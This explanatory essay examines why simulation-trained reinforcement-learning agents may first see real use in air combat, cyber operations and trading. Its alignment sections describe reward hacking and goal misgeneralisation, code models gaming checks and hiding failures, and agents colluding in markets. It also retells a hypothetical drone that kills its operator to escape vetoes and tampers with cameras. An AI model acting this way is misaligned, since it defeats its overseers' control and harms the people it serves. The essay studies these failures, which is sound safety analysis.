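# Why agents trained in simulation may reach real use first in combat, cyber operations and trading

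## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for how well it did, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. The method is far better suited to work that a program can score. For example, a program can determine who won a dogfight, a close-range fight between two fighter aircraft, but there is no such test for a social worker's recommendation on whether to take a child into care.

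Bhatti-Sinclair and Sutcliffe (2019), in *Normative and Positive Social Work in the Context of the Placement Decision*, found no generally agreed criterion for the best care decision. Many countries use "the best interests of the child". Applying that standard requires forecasting how each option will turn out over years, estimating the probability of each outcome, and weighing benefits such as a good education against others such as close personal relationships. Two competent people can justifiably reach different decisions from the same evidence. About a hundred studies across nine countries have tried to explain such decisions statistically. In the eighteen that report a measure of fit, the models explain on average a quarter of the variation, though some of the rest may reflect things that social workers notice but that are missing from case files.

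The claim is that agents trained in simulation will do real work in combat, cyber operations and trading before they do it in fields where people cannot easily tell a good result from a bad one. If so, alignment failures, in which an AI system competently pursues something its designers did not intend, may also first matter in practice in those three fields.

### How reinforcement learning works, and what a simulator supplies

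DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the procedure for a simulated F-16. Their employer, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, built the simulator for a contest between dogfighting programs, whose winner went on to beat a human pilot 5-0 in what an officer quoted in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) called a "limited environment". (DARPA is the US military's advanced research agency.)

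At each step the agent, meaning the program in training, observes the state of the fight: where the two aircraft are, how fast they are going and which way they point. It acts by setting the throttle, stick and rudder. The simulator works out the new positions and returns a reward, which may be positive or negative. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The goal is to maximize the total reward over the whole fight, so an agent can learn to give up an advantage now for a better position later. The reward is written as a function R(s, a, s′) of the present situation, the action and the situation that follows. The designers write R but not the policy, and they learn what the policy does mostly by watching it.

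All this takes a great deal of practice, which the simulator makes feasible. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that learning algorithms often need millions of simulation steps. According to DeMay and colleagues, the dogfight suited the method because the simulation ran much faster than real time, the fight had fixed rules that translate readily into a reward, and much of the software for connecting a learning program to the simulator already existed. The simulator also gave a true score at the end of each fight and let the newest agent train against stored copies of earlier ones, a technique called self-play.

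*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) describes the opposite kind of task. It calls problems such as siting a freeway or reducing crime "wicked", and contrasts them with "tame" problems such as finding checkmate in five moves. Two of the ten properties it lists bear directly on reinforcement learning. A wicked problem has no immediate or ultimate test of a solution, because the consequences keep spreading through people's lives. It also offers no chance to learn by trial and error, because every attempt has lasting effects. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then take it back. Losing a chess game or a simulated F-16 seldom affects the next attempt.

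### Three premises and a conclusion

Set out as an argument, the claim runs roughly as follows:

1. A scoreable goal, one whose achievement a computer can check quickly and without human judgment, makes it possible to train an agent by reinforcement learning.
2. A cheap simulator makes that training fast.
3. A rival makes people willing to use the result.
4. Therefore simulation-trained agents will come into real use first in the fields that have all of these features, namely air combat, cyber operations and trading.

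This claim is a conjecture drawn from several arguments, and no founding paper is known. Rittel and Webber supply the contrast between tasks with a test and tasks without one. The nearest earlier statement about trading is in *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, an Interconnects essay by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert. He suggested that automated trading "may be the most logical problem space" for reinforcement learning because the reward is simply to make money, and that medicine is harder because more of it depends on norms.

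In cyber defence, the case for reinforcement learning drew on its success at games. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how victories at Atari games, Go and chess attracted researchers to the method, and how a shared format for simple training environments, or "gyms", made the work easier. Gyms for cyber defence followed. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) argues that because reinforcement learning has beaten human adversaries in complex games, it is a natural choice for defending networks.

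In January 2026 the head of the US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that gives the plainest statement of the premise about rivals. It describes military AI as a race and tells commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", a term it does not define. One of its seven lead projects is to speed up AI-enabled simulation to stay ahead of adversaries who have AI of their own. The strategy is good evidence of willingness to move quickly, but it does not show that any particular agent is in use.

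Each premise can fail while the others hold. A military campaign, for example, has opponents but no ready-made score. In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a study from the research institute RAND, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) considered whether reinforcement learning could help a commander run a whole operation. They found that the broader the application, the harder it becomes to define precisely what to train for. Rittel and Webber had made much the same point about mathematical optimisation, where "constructing the measure of performance is the wicked part of the problem".

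A suitable simulator can be missing too. Trading has a score and plenty of competitors, but Lambert calls the dynamics of the market "very unknown", and a simulator can only reproduce dynamics that somebody understands. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* describes a military project to train an artificial commander. The researchers found no simulator with all the features they needed, so they adapted the video game StarCraft II and a military simulator called OpSim.

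The premise about a rival could be wrong in two ways. First, a rival may be unnecessary. Lambert's example of a field that suits reinforcement learning well is the electric power grid, where engineers have accurate models and clear limits, and nobody is trying to win. Second, a rival may not be enough. Network defenders face attackers every day, yet *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* reported in April 2024 that autonomous cyber agents were not in practical use. Bunch and colleagues say one likely obstacle is that people hesitate to trust a system whose reasoning they cannot follow, especially on tasks too large for them to check.

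The argument also has a gap. Its premises only give reasons why certain fields should reach real use quickly, but its conclusion is about which fields get there *first*. That conclusion also requires assuming that no other field gets there sooner by another route. This assumption needs defending, because chatbots reached mass use without an opponent to defeat.

### Two kinds of agent

The word "agent" covers two rather different things here, and what is true of one may well be false of the other.

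A small task-specific network starts with no knowledge of the world and learns one task in a simulator. The Applied Physics Laboratory's best dogfighting agents were of this kind. Such a network's good performance is due to its simulator and training. If it performs badly outside the simulator, the first explanation to consider is the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between how the simulator and the world behave, and the resulting loss of performance.

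A language-model agent is a language model, the sort of system behind a chatbot, that acts through software tools over many steps. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or finishing a piece of code. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, says this method has produced a growing share of progress in the leading models since late 2024. Some developers also use it to train models to run commands in cloud terminals and operate business software, according to Gradient Flow's *How Teams Actually Use RL to Make Agents Reliable*. An agent of this kind counts as simulation-trained if it learned much of its skill in artificial environments. It is hard to tell how much of an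 agent's skill came from that practice and how much from its earlier training on text.

The distinction changes how to read the evidence. A flight by a small network tests the claim fairly directly, because the network learned to fly in the simulator. A break-in by a language-model agent tests it less cleanly, since the model may have learned a good deal about computer security from its training text. Dates also matter, because older sources may cover a different kind of agent. The 2024 verdict on cyber defence drew on literature about agents in the game-playing tradition, and by March 2026 CNAS was describing rapid progress in the autonomous cyber abilities of language models.

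### Four stages of use

"Real use" needs a definition as well, because reports of a successful demonstration easily pass for reports of adoption. Four stages keep them apart.

| Stage | What it means |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | The agent acts in an artificial environment. This includes a cyber range, an isolated network of real or emulated machines for practice and testing. |
| Live test | The agent controls a real aircraft, or acts on a real network or market, and the purpose is to find out how it performs. |
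| Supervised operational use | The agent does real work while a person approves its actions, or watches and can override them. |
| Unsupervised operational use | The agent does real work and nobody is in a position to approve or override its actions before they take effect. |

The line between a live test and operational use follows the US Department of Defense's established practice of grading technologies on nine readiness levels. In the version that the National Academies print, a prototype in a testbed aircraft is an example of level 7, and a system that has passed its flight qualification is at level 8. A system reaches level 9 only after it succeeds in actual missions. The programme that the dogfight contest helped prepare for planned to move its algorithms from simulation to small drones and then to full-size F-16s, but even the F-16 step is a live test.

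Readiness levels do not record whether a human supervises a system, so the line between supervised and unsupervised use has to come from somewhere else. US weapons policy offers a starting point. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), that year's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises. The 2012 version, quoted in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describes these as systems whose operators can override them. A supervised weapon may thus be officially autonomous and still belong to the third stage.

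### What counts as an alignment failure

CNAS defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue the objectives their makers intended. A failure of alignment is different from ordinary unreliability. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery kept it from intercepting a Scud, and 28 American soldiers died. The battery had the right objective but failed to carry it out, and better software would have helped. Making a misaligned system more capable can do more harm, because a targeting system that has learned to pick out the wrong targets will then find more of them.

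In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Laboratories often call it reward hacking. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent instead turned the red block upside down, which raised that face. The specification includes the training environment as well as the reward, so the loophole can also be in the simulator. One simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

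Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. This can happen even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game in which the only reward was 10 points for fetching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Running right had earned the same reward as fetching the coin throughout training, and the agents had evidently learned to run right.

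Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. Let τ be the agent's behaviour in the new setting, p_agt(τ) the probability of that behaviour if the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) its probability if the agent is a mechanism nobody has optimised for anything. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). An agent that blunders into a wall fails the second condition. An agent that exploited a loophole in its reward specification would fail the first if the loophole was still open, because it would earn a high reward under the specification as written.

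In the coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the researchers knew which feature to vary, while the designers of a combat or market simulator have to guess which of its regularities won't hold in the real world.

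The agents in these experiments were small networks that could not understand what their designers wanted or hide anything. Language models can fail in the same ways. For example, CNAS notes that code-writing models may learn to pass automated checks by exploiting loopholes. Unlike narrower systems, language models also have a general ability to recognise such failures and conceal them, because they are trained on a great deal of human writing about goals and deception.

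## How a scoreable goal speeds training, and what the score leaves out

People could never grade all the practice that reinforcement learning requires. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (2023), Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues from Airbus and the German armed forces trained a program to command tank companies in a simulated battle. Using one server with two graphics cards, they ran a billion simulation steps in seven days, or about 1,650 a second. A person who took ten seconds to grade each step would need more than 300 years of nonstop work.

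A duel is even simpler to grade. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss (r₁ + r₂ = 0), so a single number records the result for both. If the first aircraft gets +1 for a kill, the second gets −1. Nobody has to decide how much a tight turn or a full fuel tank is worth, because these count only if they help to win.

The same number can rank agents against each other. DeMay and colleagues rated their dogfighting programs with the Elo system from chess, which treats each result as a random draw around a player's underlying skill, so an accurate rating takes many games. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 10,000 fights. A program can routinely score that many, which would exhaust a panel of expert judges.

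### Sparse rewards and reward shaping

A win-or-lose score is hard to learn from because it arrives only at the end. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse. An untrained agent moves the stick more or less at random and hardly ever shoots anything down, so it gets almost no information about what would work better. When it does win, it can't tell from the score which of several thousand control movements made the difference.

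One remedy is reward shaping, in which designers add small intermediate rewards for behaviour that experts consider good. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages unintended behaviour. It can also keep the agent from finding the best policy, because the designers have already specified part of the solution.

For example, suppose a kill earns 1 point and ends the fight, and the designers add 0.01 points for every step in which the agent's aircraft is aimed at its opponent. A five-minute fight at ten steps a second has 3,000 steps, so an agent that stays behind its opponent and never fires can collect 30 points. An agent that shoots the opponent down after one minute collects at most 7. Unless the training method heavily discounts later points, it will favour the agent that never fires.

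Designers can avoid this trap by rewarding changes in position instead of position itself. Let Φ(s) be their estimate of how good position s is, and let the bonus for moving from s to s′ be Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole fight the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If the designers also set Φ to zero once a fight is over, the bonuses add up to −Φ(start) whatever the agent did. The bonuses can speed up learning, and even a poor estimate can't change which policy is best under the true score. But they don't correct a true score that is incomplete.

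The other main remedy is curriculum learning, which the Applied Physics Laboratory used to train its own agents. The agent starts on an easier task, and each time it reaches a target win ratio, the training program moves the task a step closer to the real fight. A well-designed curriculum can make shaping unnecessary, but Möbius and colleagues used both. Their agent began with a fixed objective and some "helping rewards", and later trained on objectives drawn at random. It gave its orders in a language of 22 symbols, and the team had to add a reward just for producing meaningful sentences.

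### Why measurable goals should advance first

Several writers have argued that AI will advance fastest wherever success is easy to measure. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano also contrasts, for example, reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime. Easily measured goals are already easier to pursue, and he expected machine learning to widen the gap because it can try out a huge number of strategies.

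Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), turned the idea into a rule about training. The easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Wei, an AI researcher, lists five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
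- the check can rank solutions, and not merely pass or fail them.

His explanation is that a neural network learns in small steps, and these conditions allow many steps with a lot of information in each. He thinks the speed of this cycle is why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar point in November 2025 by asking how far an AI can "practice" a task. For practice to work, the agent must be able to start again and make many attempts, which a good simulator allows, and it must also get a reward for each attempt.

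A simulated dogfight meets Wei's conditions well. Trading meets them less well than it first appears, because profit is a noisy measure of skill. Most traders would be pleased with a strategy whose average yearly profit equals the standard deviation of its yearly profits. After n years, the standard error of that average is the standard deviation divided by √n, so it takes four years of results for the average to stand two standard errors above zero.

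Wei's evidence for his rule is weaker than his reasoning. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, and the benchmark record can't show that AI takes longer to solve hard-to-verify tasks.

Better evidence comes from METR, which set out to test both kinds of task. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it measures tasks by how long they take people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks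 that required judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some other capabilities kept improving exponentially.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

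These results fit the argument from measurability, but they don't isolate the cause. Open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and messier than tasks with an automatic check, which alone might explain why models struggle with them. The results are also limited evidence about adoption. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms society more than progress in capabilities does. A field could therefore be ahead in training agents but late in using them.

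### When a better score does not serve the purpose

However, a higher score may not mean progress towards the goal it was meant to measure. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. Once people start aiming for a high score, the score becomes a less reliable guide to whatever it was supposed to track. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how optimising a metric can improve a system up to a point, beyond which further optimisation is useless or harmful.

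Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies this to AI companies that train models against their own tests. His strongest example comes from programming, which has some of the best automatic checks of any field. The SWE-bench benchmark tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. Reed reports that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

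Reed is also fairly confident, though he admits he is partly guessing, that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. He thinks simulation can't fill such gaps, because developers couldn't tell whether the simulator was rewarding the right thing, and because in a market the relevant facts don't exist until people make their choices. If he is right, a company could train an excellent drone pilot in simulation and still not know which drones to build.

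Other comparisons between tests and real work also show large gaps. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the companies' everyday tasks differ from those in the benchmarks.

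A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored well in its developer's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals (Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

The sepsis tool also shows the limits of the reply. A good score was enough for hospitals to adopt it, and its poor performance was discovered only later. So the gap between score and purpose doesn't necessarily keep agents out of combat or trading, and some may be put to use before anyone finds out what their scores left out.

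### A clear goal inside an unclear one

Whether a task can be scored depends on how broadly one defines it. Shooting down an aircraft is easy to score, but it is part of winning a war lawfully, which is harder to score.

Möbius and colleagues note that units rewarded only for eliminating enemies may neglect their own casualties and the objective of the battle. They therefore let a human operator set the objective in words and change it during the fight, for example from moving unseen to destroying the enemy. Someone still had to write a separate reward function for each objective. For fixed boundaries such as no-go areas, they suggest changing the simulation itself. That works for limits that can be drawn on a map, but many rules of war can't be.

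The law of armed conflict prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A program can estimate both, but there is no agreement on how much harm a given advantage justifies. In Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy, says people in national security tend to agree on values but disagree on how to reconcile them when they conflict. The article gives the example of a collision-avoidance system that must hit either a crewed military aircraft from its own side or a private plane carrying foreign civilians, a choice its programmers have to make in advance.

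Christiano was more hopeful about the basic prohibition on killing. In a comment under his 2019 essay, he wrote that designers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions predicted to produce videos that people would rate as acceptable. He thought the real difficulty was subtler goals. Carl Shulman, another commenter, objected that such a system might tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that most ways of doing so would leave hints along the way, which a weaker AI could recognise.

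The suggestion is less useful for weapons, whoever is right about the camera. A weapon is supposed to kill only certain people, and video of an air strike may not show whether the dead were combatants.

In cyber operations, the scoreable part is often access. If the task is to reach a protected file, a program can plant a secret string in the file and check whether the agent reports it. The check doesn't measure whether the agent had permission to use the route it took. Designers can partly score permission by listing the machines the agent may touch, but a list won't anticipate every route, and the limits of an assignment also depend on what its owner meant.

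Profit has the same defect, because it does not by itself distinguish a useful trade from a fraudulent one. A trader who manipulates a price can earn as much as one who forecasts it correctly, and so can agents that learn to collude. Christiano's essay describes the problem more generally. Companies serve consumers "as measured by profit", and in his scenario this eventually comes to mean manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. He supports the scenario with reasoning and no data, but the weakness in the measure is real and is part of why markets have regulators.

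### The price of a collision

Even a dogfight has a question that its score can't answer. The following numbers are invented. A head-on gun attack wins 80% of fights, loses 15% and ends in a collision in the other 5%. An attack from behind wins 70%, loses 28% and draws 2%. A win scores +1, a loss −1, and a draw or a collision 0. The average scores are:

- head-on: 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65
- from behind: 0.70 − 0.28 = 0.42

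Training would favour the head-on attack, and Heron Systems' agent, which won the AlphaDogfight contest, was known for aggressive forward gun attacks. Suppose the score deducts c points for a collision. The agent should prefer to attack from behind only when 0.65 − 0.05c < 0.42, which means the penalty for a collision must be more than 4.6 times the reward for a kill. Scoring a collision as an ordinary loss, with c = 1, lowers the head-on attack's score only to 0.60.

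Zero-sum scoring can lead even a careful designer to score collisions as zero, because the two sides' rewards must add up to zero. Both aircraft suffer the same fate in a collision, so they should get the same reward, and that reward can only be zero. The score therefore can't show that both sides lost.

Giving both sides a penalty for a collision fixes this, but the game is then no longer zero-sum, so one number can't describe the result for both. The game also resembles chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If the opponent will turn away to avoid the penalty, an agent can gain by holding its course. A larger penalty may therefore make some agents more cautious and easier for others to bully.

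The head-on attack loses the agent's own aircraft in 20% of fights, counting collisions, compared with 28% for the rear attack. It also destroys the enemy in 85% of fights, compared with 70%. A commander who cared only about how many aircraft each side lost should therefore choose the head-on attack, so in a real war a collision may deserve very little penalty.

The right penalty for a collision is completely different in a practice flight, where a "loss" is a simulated hit that does no damage, but a collision destroys two real aircraft and may kill their pilots. The penalty could be thousands of points. The same policy might be sensible in one setting and disastrous in the other, and the designers can't tell from the simulator which penalty to use.

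A penalty that is large enough in reality can still fail in training if the simulator underestimates the chance of a collision. Suppose the designers choose c = 10, and the head-on attack's advantage in wins minus losses stays at 0.23. The rear attack is then better only if the chance of a collision in a head-on attack is above 2.3%. If the true chance is 5% but the simulator produces collisions in only 1% of head-on attacks, the agent will learn to attack head-on.

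### A drone that attacks its operator

The best-known story about a missing penalty in a military reward describes events that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, and Simon Willison (2023) preserves the society's original summary. In the story, an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final "go" or "no-go". Because training had reinforced destroying the sites, the drone came to treat "no-go" decisions as obstacles to its mission and attacked the operator in the simulation.

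Many people, including reporters, believed this account. Hamilton then clarified that it was a thought experiment and that no one had ever run such a simulation. He still called it a "plausible outcome", according to Undark.

The story therefore isn't evidence that any drone has behaved this way, but a simple example can test its reasoning. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator vetoes three. A drone that obeys earns 7 points. If the reward counts every destroyed site, even vetoed ones, the drone has an incentive to remove the operator first, because it can then earn 10.

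However, a drone could learn to attack its operator by trial and error only if the simulator let it hit the operator and stopped issuing vetoes once the operator was dead. The drone would also have to try the attack by chance during training. A small network that had never encountered any of this would have no basis for trying it. A language-model agent might work it out without practice, since it has already learned what operators do.

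In Hamilton's story, the drone's incentive to kill its operator depends on how the reward is worded. If the drone loses points only for striking after a "no-go", it can kill the operator and then strike without penalty. If it earns points only for sites on which the operator has said "go", killing the operator stops it from earning any more. The second wording removes the original incentive but creates a milder one to make doubtful targets look certain, because the drone earns more whenever the operator says "go".

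## How simulators and self-play produce skill, and why it can fail against a real opponent

A dogfighting agent needs an opponent to train against. Early in training, any competent opponent would beat it every time, and later few people could give it a useful match. Self-play deals with both problems by training the agent against copies of itself, which improve as it does.

The Applied Physics Laboratory's procedure, as DeMay and colleagues describe it, runs as follows:

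1. The training program keeps a store of past agents, frozen so that they no longer learn.
2. It draws opponents for the newest agent from this store at random, usually favouring those with higher Elo ratings.
3. The newest agent fights them and learns from the results.
4. From time to time the program calculates what share of these fights the newest agent has won.
5. Once that share reaches a set threshold, the program copies the agent into the store as a new opponent, and training continues under the next version number.

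Each promotion makes the store harder to beat, so the agent always has an opponent near its own level, and nobody has to supply recordings of human pilots. Weaker agents stay in the store so that the agent doesn't overfit, or learn tricks that work against only one opponent. DeMay and colleagues expected that, with the right training, an agent would know broadly how to react even to opponents it had never fought.

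Rock-paper-scissors shows why the store of past versions matters. If an agent trains only against its latest version, and that version always plays rock, the agent learns paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but after a hundred versions the agent is no better than at the start. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard remedy, fictitious self-play, in which the agent learns the best response to the whole mixture of past strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, that mixture tends towards a third of each move, which no strategy can beat on average. In harder games, the agent wastes much of its practice on opponents that are far too weak or too strong, so a prioritised form of the method picks challenging opponents more often.

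Designers can also add opponents by hand. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained a poker agent against strong agents, many of its own past versions, and deliberately flawed players modelled on common types of human player. Self-play would probably not keep producing these flawed players, because training removes their mistakes.

These methods widen the range of opponents, but every opponent is still either produced by training or invented by a designer. If a tactic loses to every competent player, past agents will have dropped it early or never tried it, so the newest agent gets almost no practice against it.

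### When the simulator is wrong

Self-play can't reveal errors in the simulator, because both sides fly in the same one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, write the resulting loss of performance as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where π is the policy, and ψ_s and ψ_r are the same measure of performance taken in simulation and in reality. An agent that wins 90% of simulated fights and 70% of real ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. The loss can come from what the agent observes (a real sensor is noisy or late), from what its actions do (a real rudder responds after a delay), from how the world changes (the simulated drag is too low), or from a reward that leaves out part of the real objective.

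The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator's settings during training. If engineers know only that an aircraft's drag lies within a range, they can draw a new value from that range for every simulated fight. The agent then has to learn a policy that works across the range, and the real aircraft is less likely to behave in ways the agent did not encounter in training. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes changes to how a scene looks, such as its lighting and textures, from changes to its physics, such as masses and friction.

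*World Models* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that policies trained with randomisation can transfer to the real world if the simulated conditions cover the real ones reasonably well. It still calls the sim-to-real gap one of the most significant practical obstacles. Randomisation can also reduce performance, since a policy that must fly both a heavy aircraft and a light one may fly neither as well as a policy trained for that aircraft alone.

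Engineers can instead fit the simulator to real data. They record how an aircraft responds to its controls and adjust the simulator until it reproduces the recordings, or they train a correction that makes simulated transitions realistic. They can also fly the policy in live tests, correct the simulator where the aircraft departed from its predictions, and retrain. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes methods that do some of this automatically. Some widen the range of simulated conditions as the agent improves, and others use real-world runs to update that range.

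Fitting and retraining both need real data. This need is central to journalist Timothy B. Lee's argument in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI. Lee thinks that people who expect superintelligence have drawn the wrong conclusions from computer chess. A chess program can practise without data about the world because the rules of chess describe the game completely. In other domains, he argues, people must gather data before they can build a realistic simulation.

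One reader replied that a superintelligence would run more accurate simulations than human engineers do, but agreed that it would still need outside data. Another pointed out that destruction is much easier than creation, and that disabling vehicles is easier than navigating roads and traffic laws. If so, a combat agent might manage with a cruder simulator than a driving agent, though this argument is weaker when the vehicle's crew is trying to survive.

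Lee's argument applies unequally to the three fields. Engineers have had decades to measure how fighter aircraft fly, and a practice network can run the same software as a real one. A market simulator has to include how other traders will respond to the agent's own orders, which is much harder to measure. Nobody has data on how an enemy will fly against autonomous aircraft in a future war.

### How small errors add up

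The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, puts a limit on the harm that an inaccurate simulator can do. It makes these assumptions:

- The simulator's rewards are correct, and each step's reward lies between 0 and R.
- For every situation and every action, the simulated and real probabilities of what happens next differ by at most d in total variation. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event.
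- A reward t steps in the future counts for gᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor g is less than 1.

Let V be a policy's value, meaning its expected total of discounted rewards. Then

|V_sim − V_real| ≤ g d R / (1 − g)²

At each step, the simulation and the world have a chance of at most d of producing different outcomes. After that, their total rewards can differ by at most R/(1 − g), the total an agent would collect by earning the largest reward for ever. Each step therefore adds at most g × d × R/(1 − g) to the difference, and summing over all the discounted steps multiplies this by another 1/(1 − g).

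The squared term makes the bound grow quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With d = 0.001 and R = 1:

| Discount factor g | Largest possible value | Largest error in value | Error as a share of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 99.9% |

At ten steps a second, a discount factor of 0.999 means looking roughly 100 seconds ahead, a third of a five-minute fight. Even over that short horizon, the lemma guarantees almost nothing, although the simulator's probabilities are never off by more than one in a thousand.

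Choosing a policy by its simulated score can double the loss, because the score may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for a better one. With g = 0.99, the chosen policy could fall short of the best real policy by as much as 19.8.

These are worst cases, in which every error pushes in the same harmful direction and the policy has no chance to recover. In practice, an aircraft that drifts slightly off its predicted path can often steer back, and many policies trained in much less accurate simulators than this one work well in the real world. The lemma explains why a small error can matter a great deal, but it doesn't predict that it usually will.

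### An opponent who looks for the errors

The lemma applies only if d holds in every situation. Engineers generally measure something weaker, the average error over the situations they have recorded. That may be good enough for wind, which doesn't depend on where the simulator is wrong, but an opponent can steer the fight towards the situations where it is wrong.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a simulator is accurate except for one rare manoeuvre, and an agent trained in it wins 80% of real fights without the manoeuvre and 10% of fights with it. If the manoeuvre comes up by chance in 1% of fights, the agent wins 79.3% overall, and the flaw would be hard to notice. If an opponent learns to force the manoeuvre in 80% of fights, the agent wins 24%.

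The opponent is also part of the world that the simulator has to predict. Let σ(b|s) be the probability that the opponent makes move b in situation s, and let P(s′|s,a,b) be the probability that situation s′ follows when the agent makes move a. From the agent's point of view, the probability of s′ is

T(s′|s,a) = Σ_b σ(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b)

Even if the physics P is perfect, T is wrong whenever the real opponent behaves differently from the training opponents. If the real opponent regularly makes moves the training opponents never made, the error d can be close to 1. The lemma's bound then far exceeds the largest possible value, so it guarantees nothing.

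For a contest, then, a more useful question is how badly a policy could do against *any* opponent. Its exploitability is

E(π) = v* − min_σ u(π, σ)

where u(π, σ) is the policy's average payoff against opponent σ, and v* is its payoff when both sides play optimally. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses half of all rounds to an opponent who always plays paper, and wins a quarter. The average payoff is −0.25, so the exploitability is 0.25. Choosing each move a third of the time brings it down to 0.

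Because no one can check every opponent in a large game, researchers freeze the policy and train a new agent to beat it. The new agent's success gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a better opponent might exist. If the new agent fails, the policy may be robust, or the search for an opponent may have been too weak.

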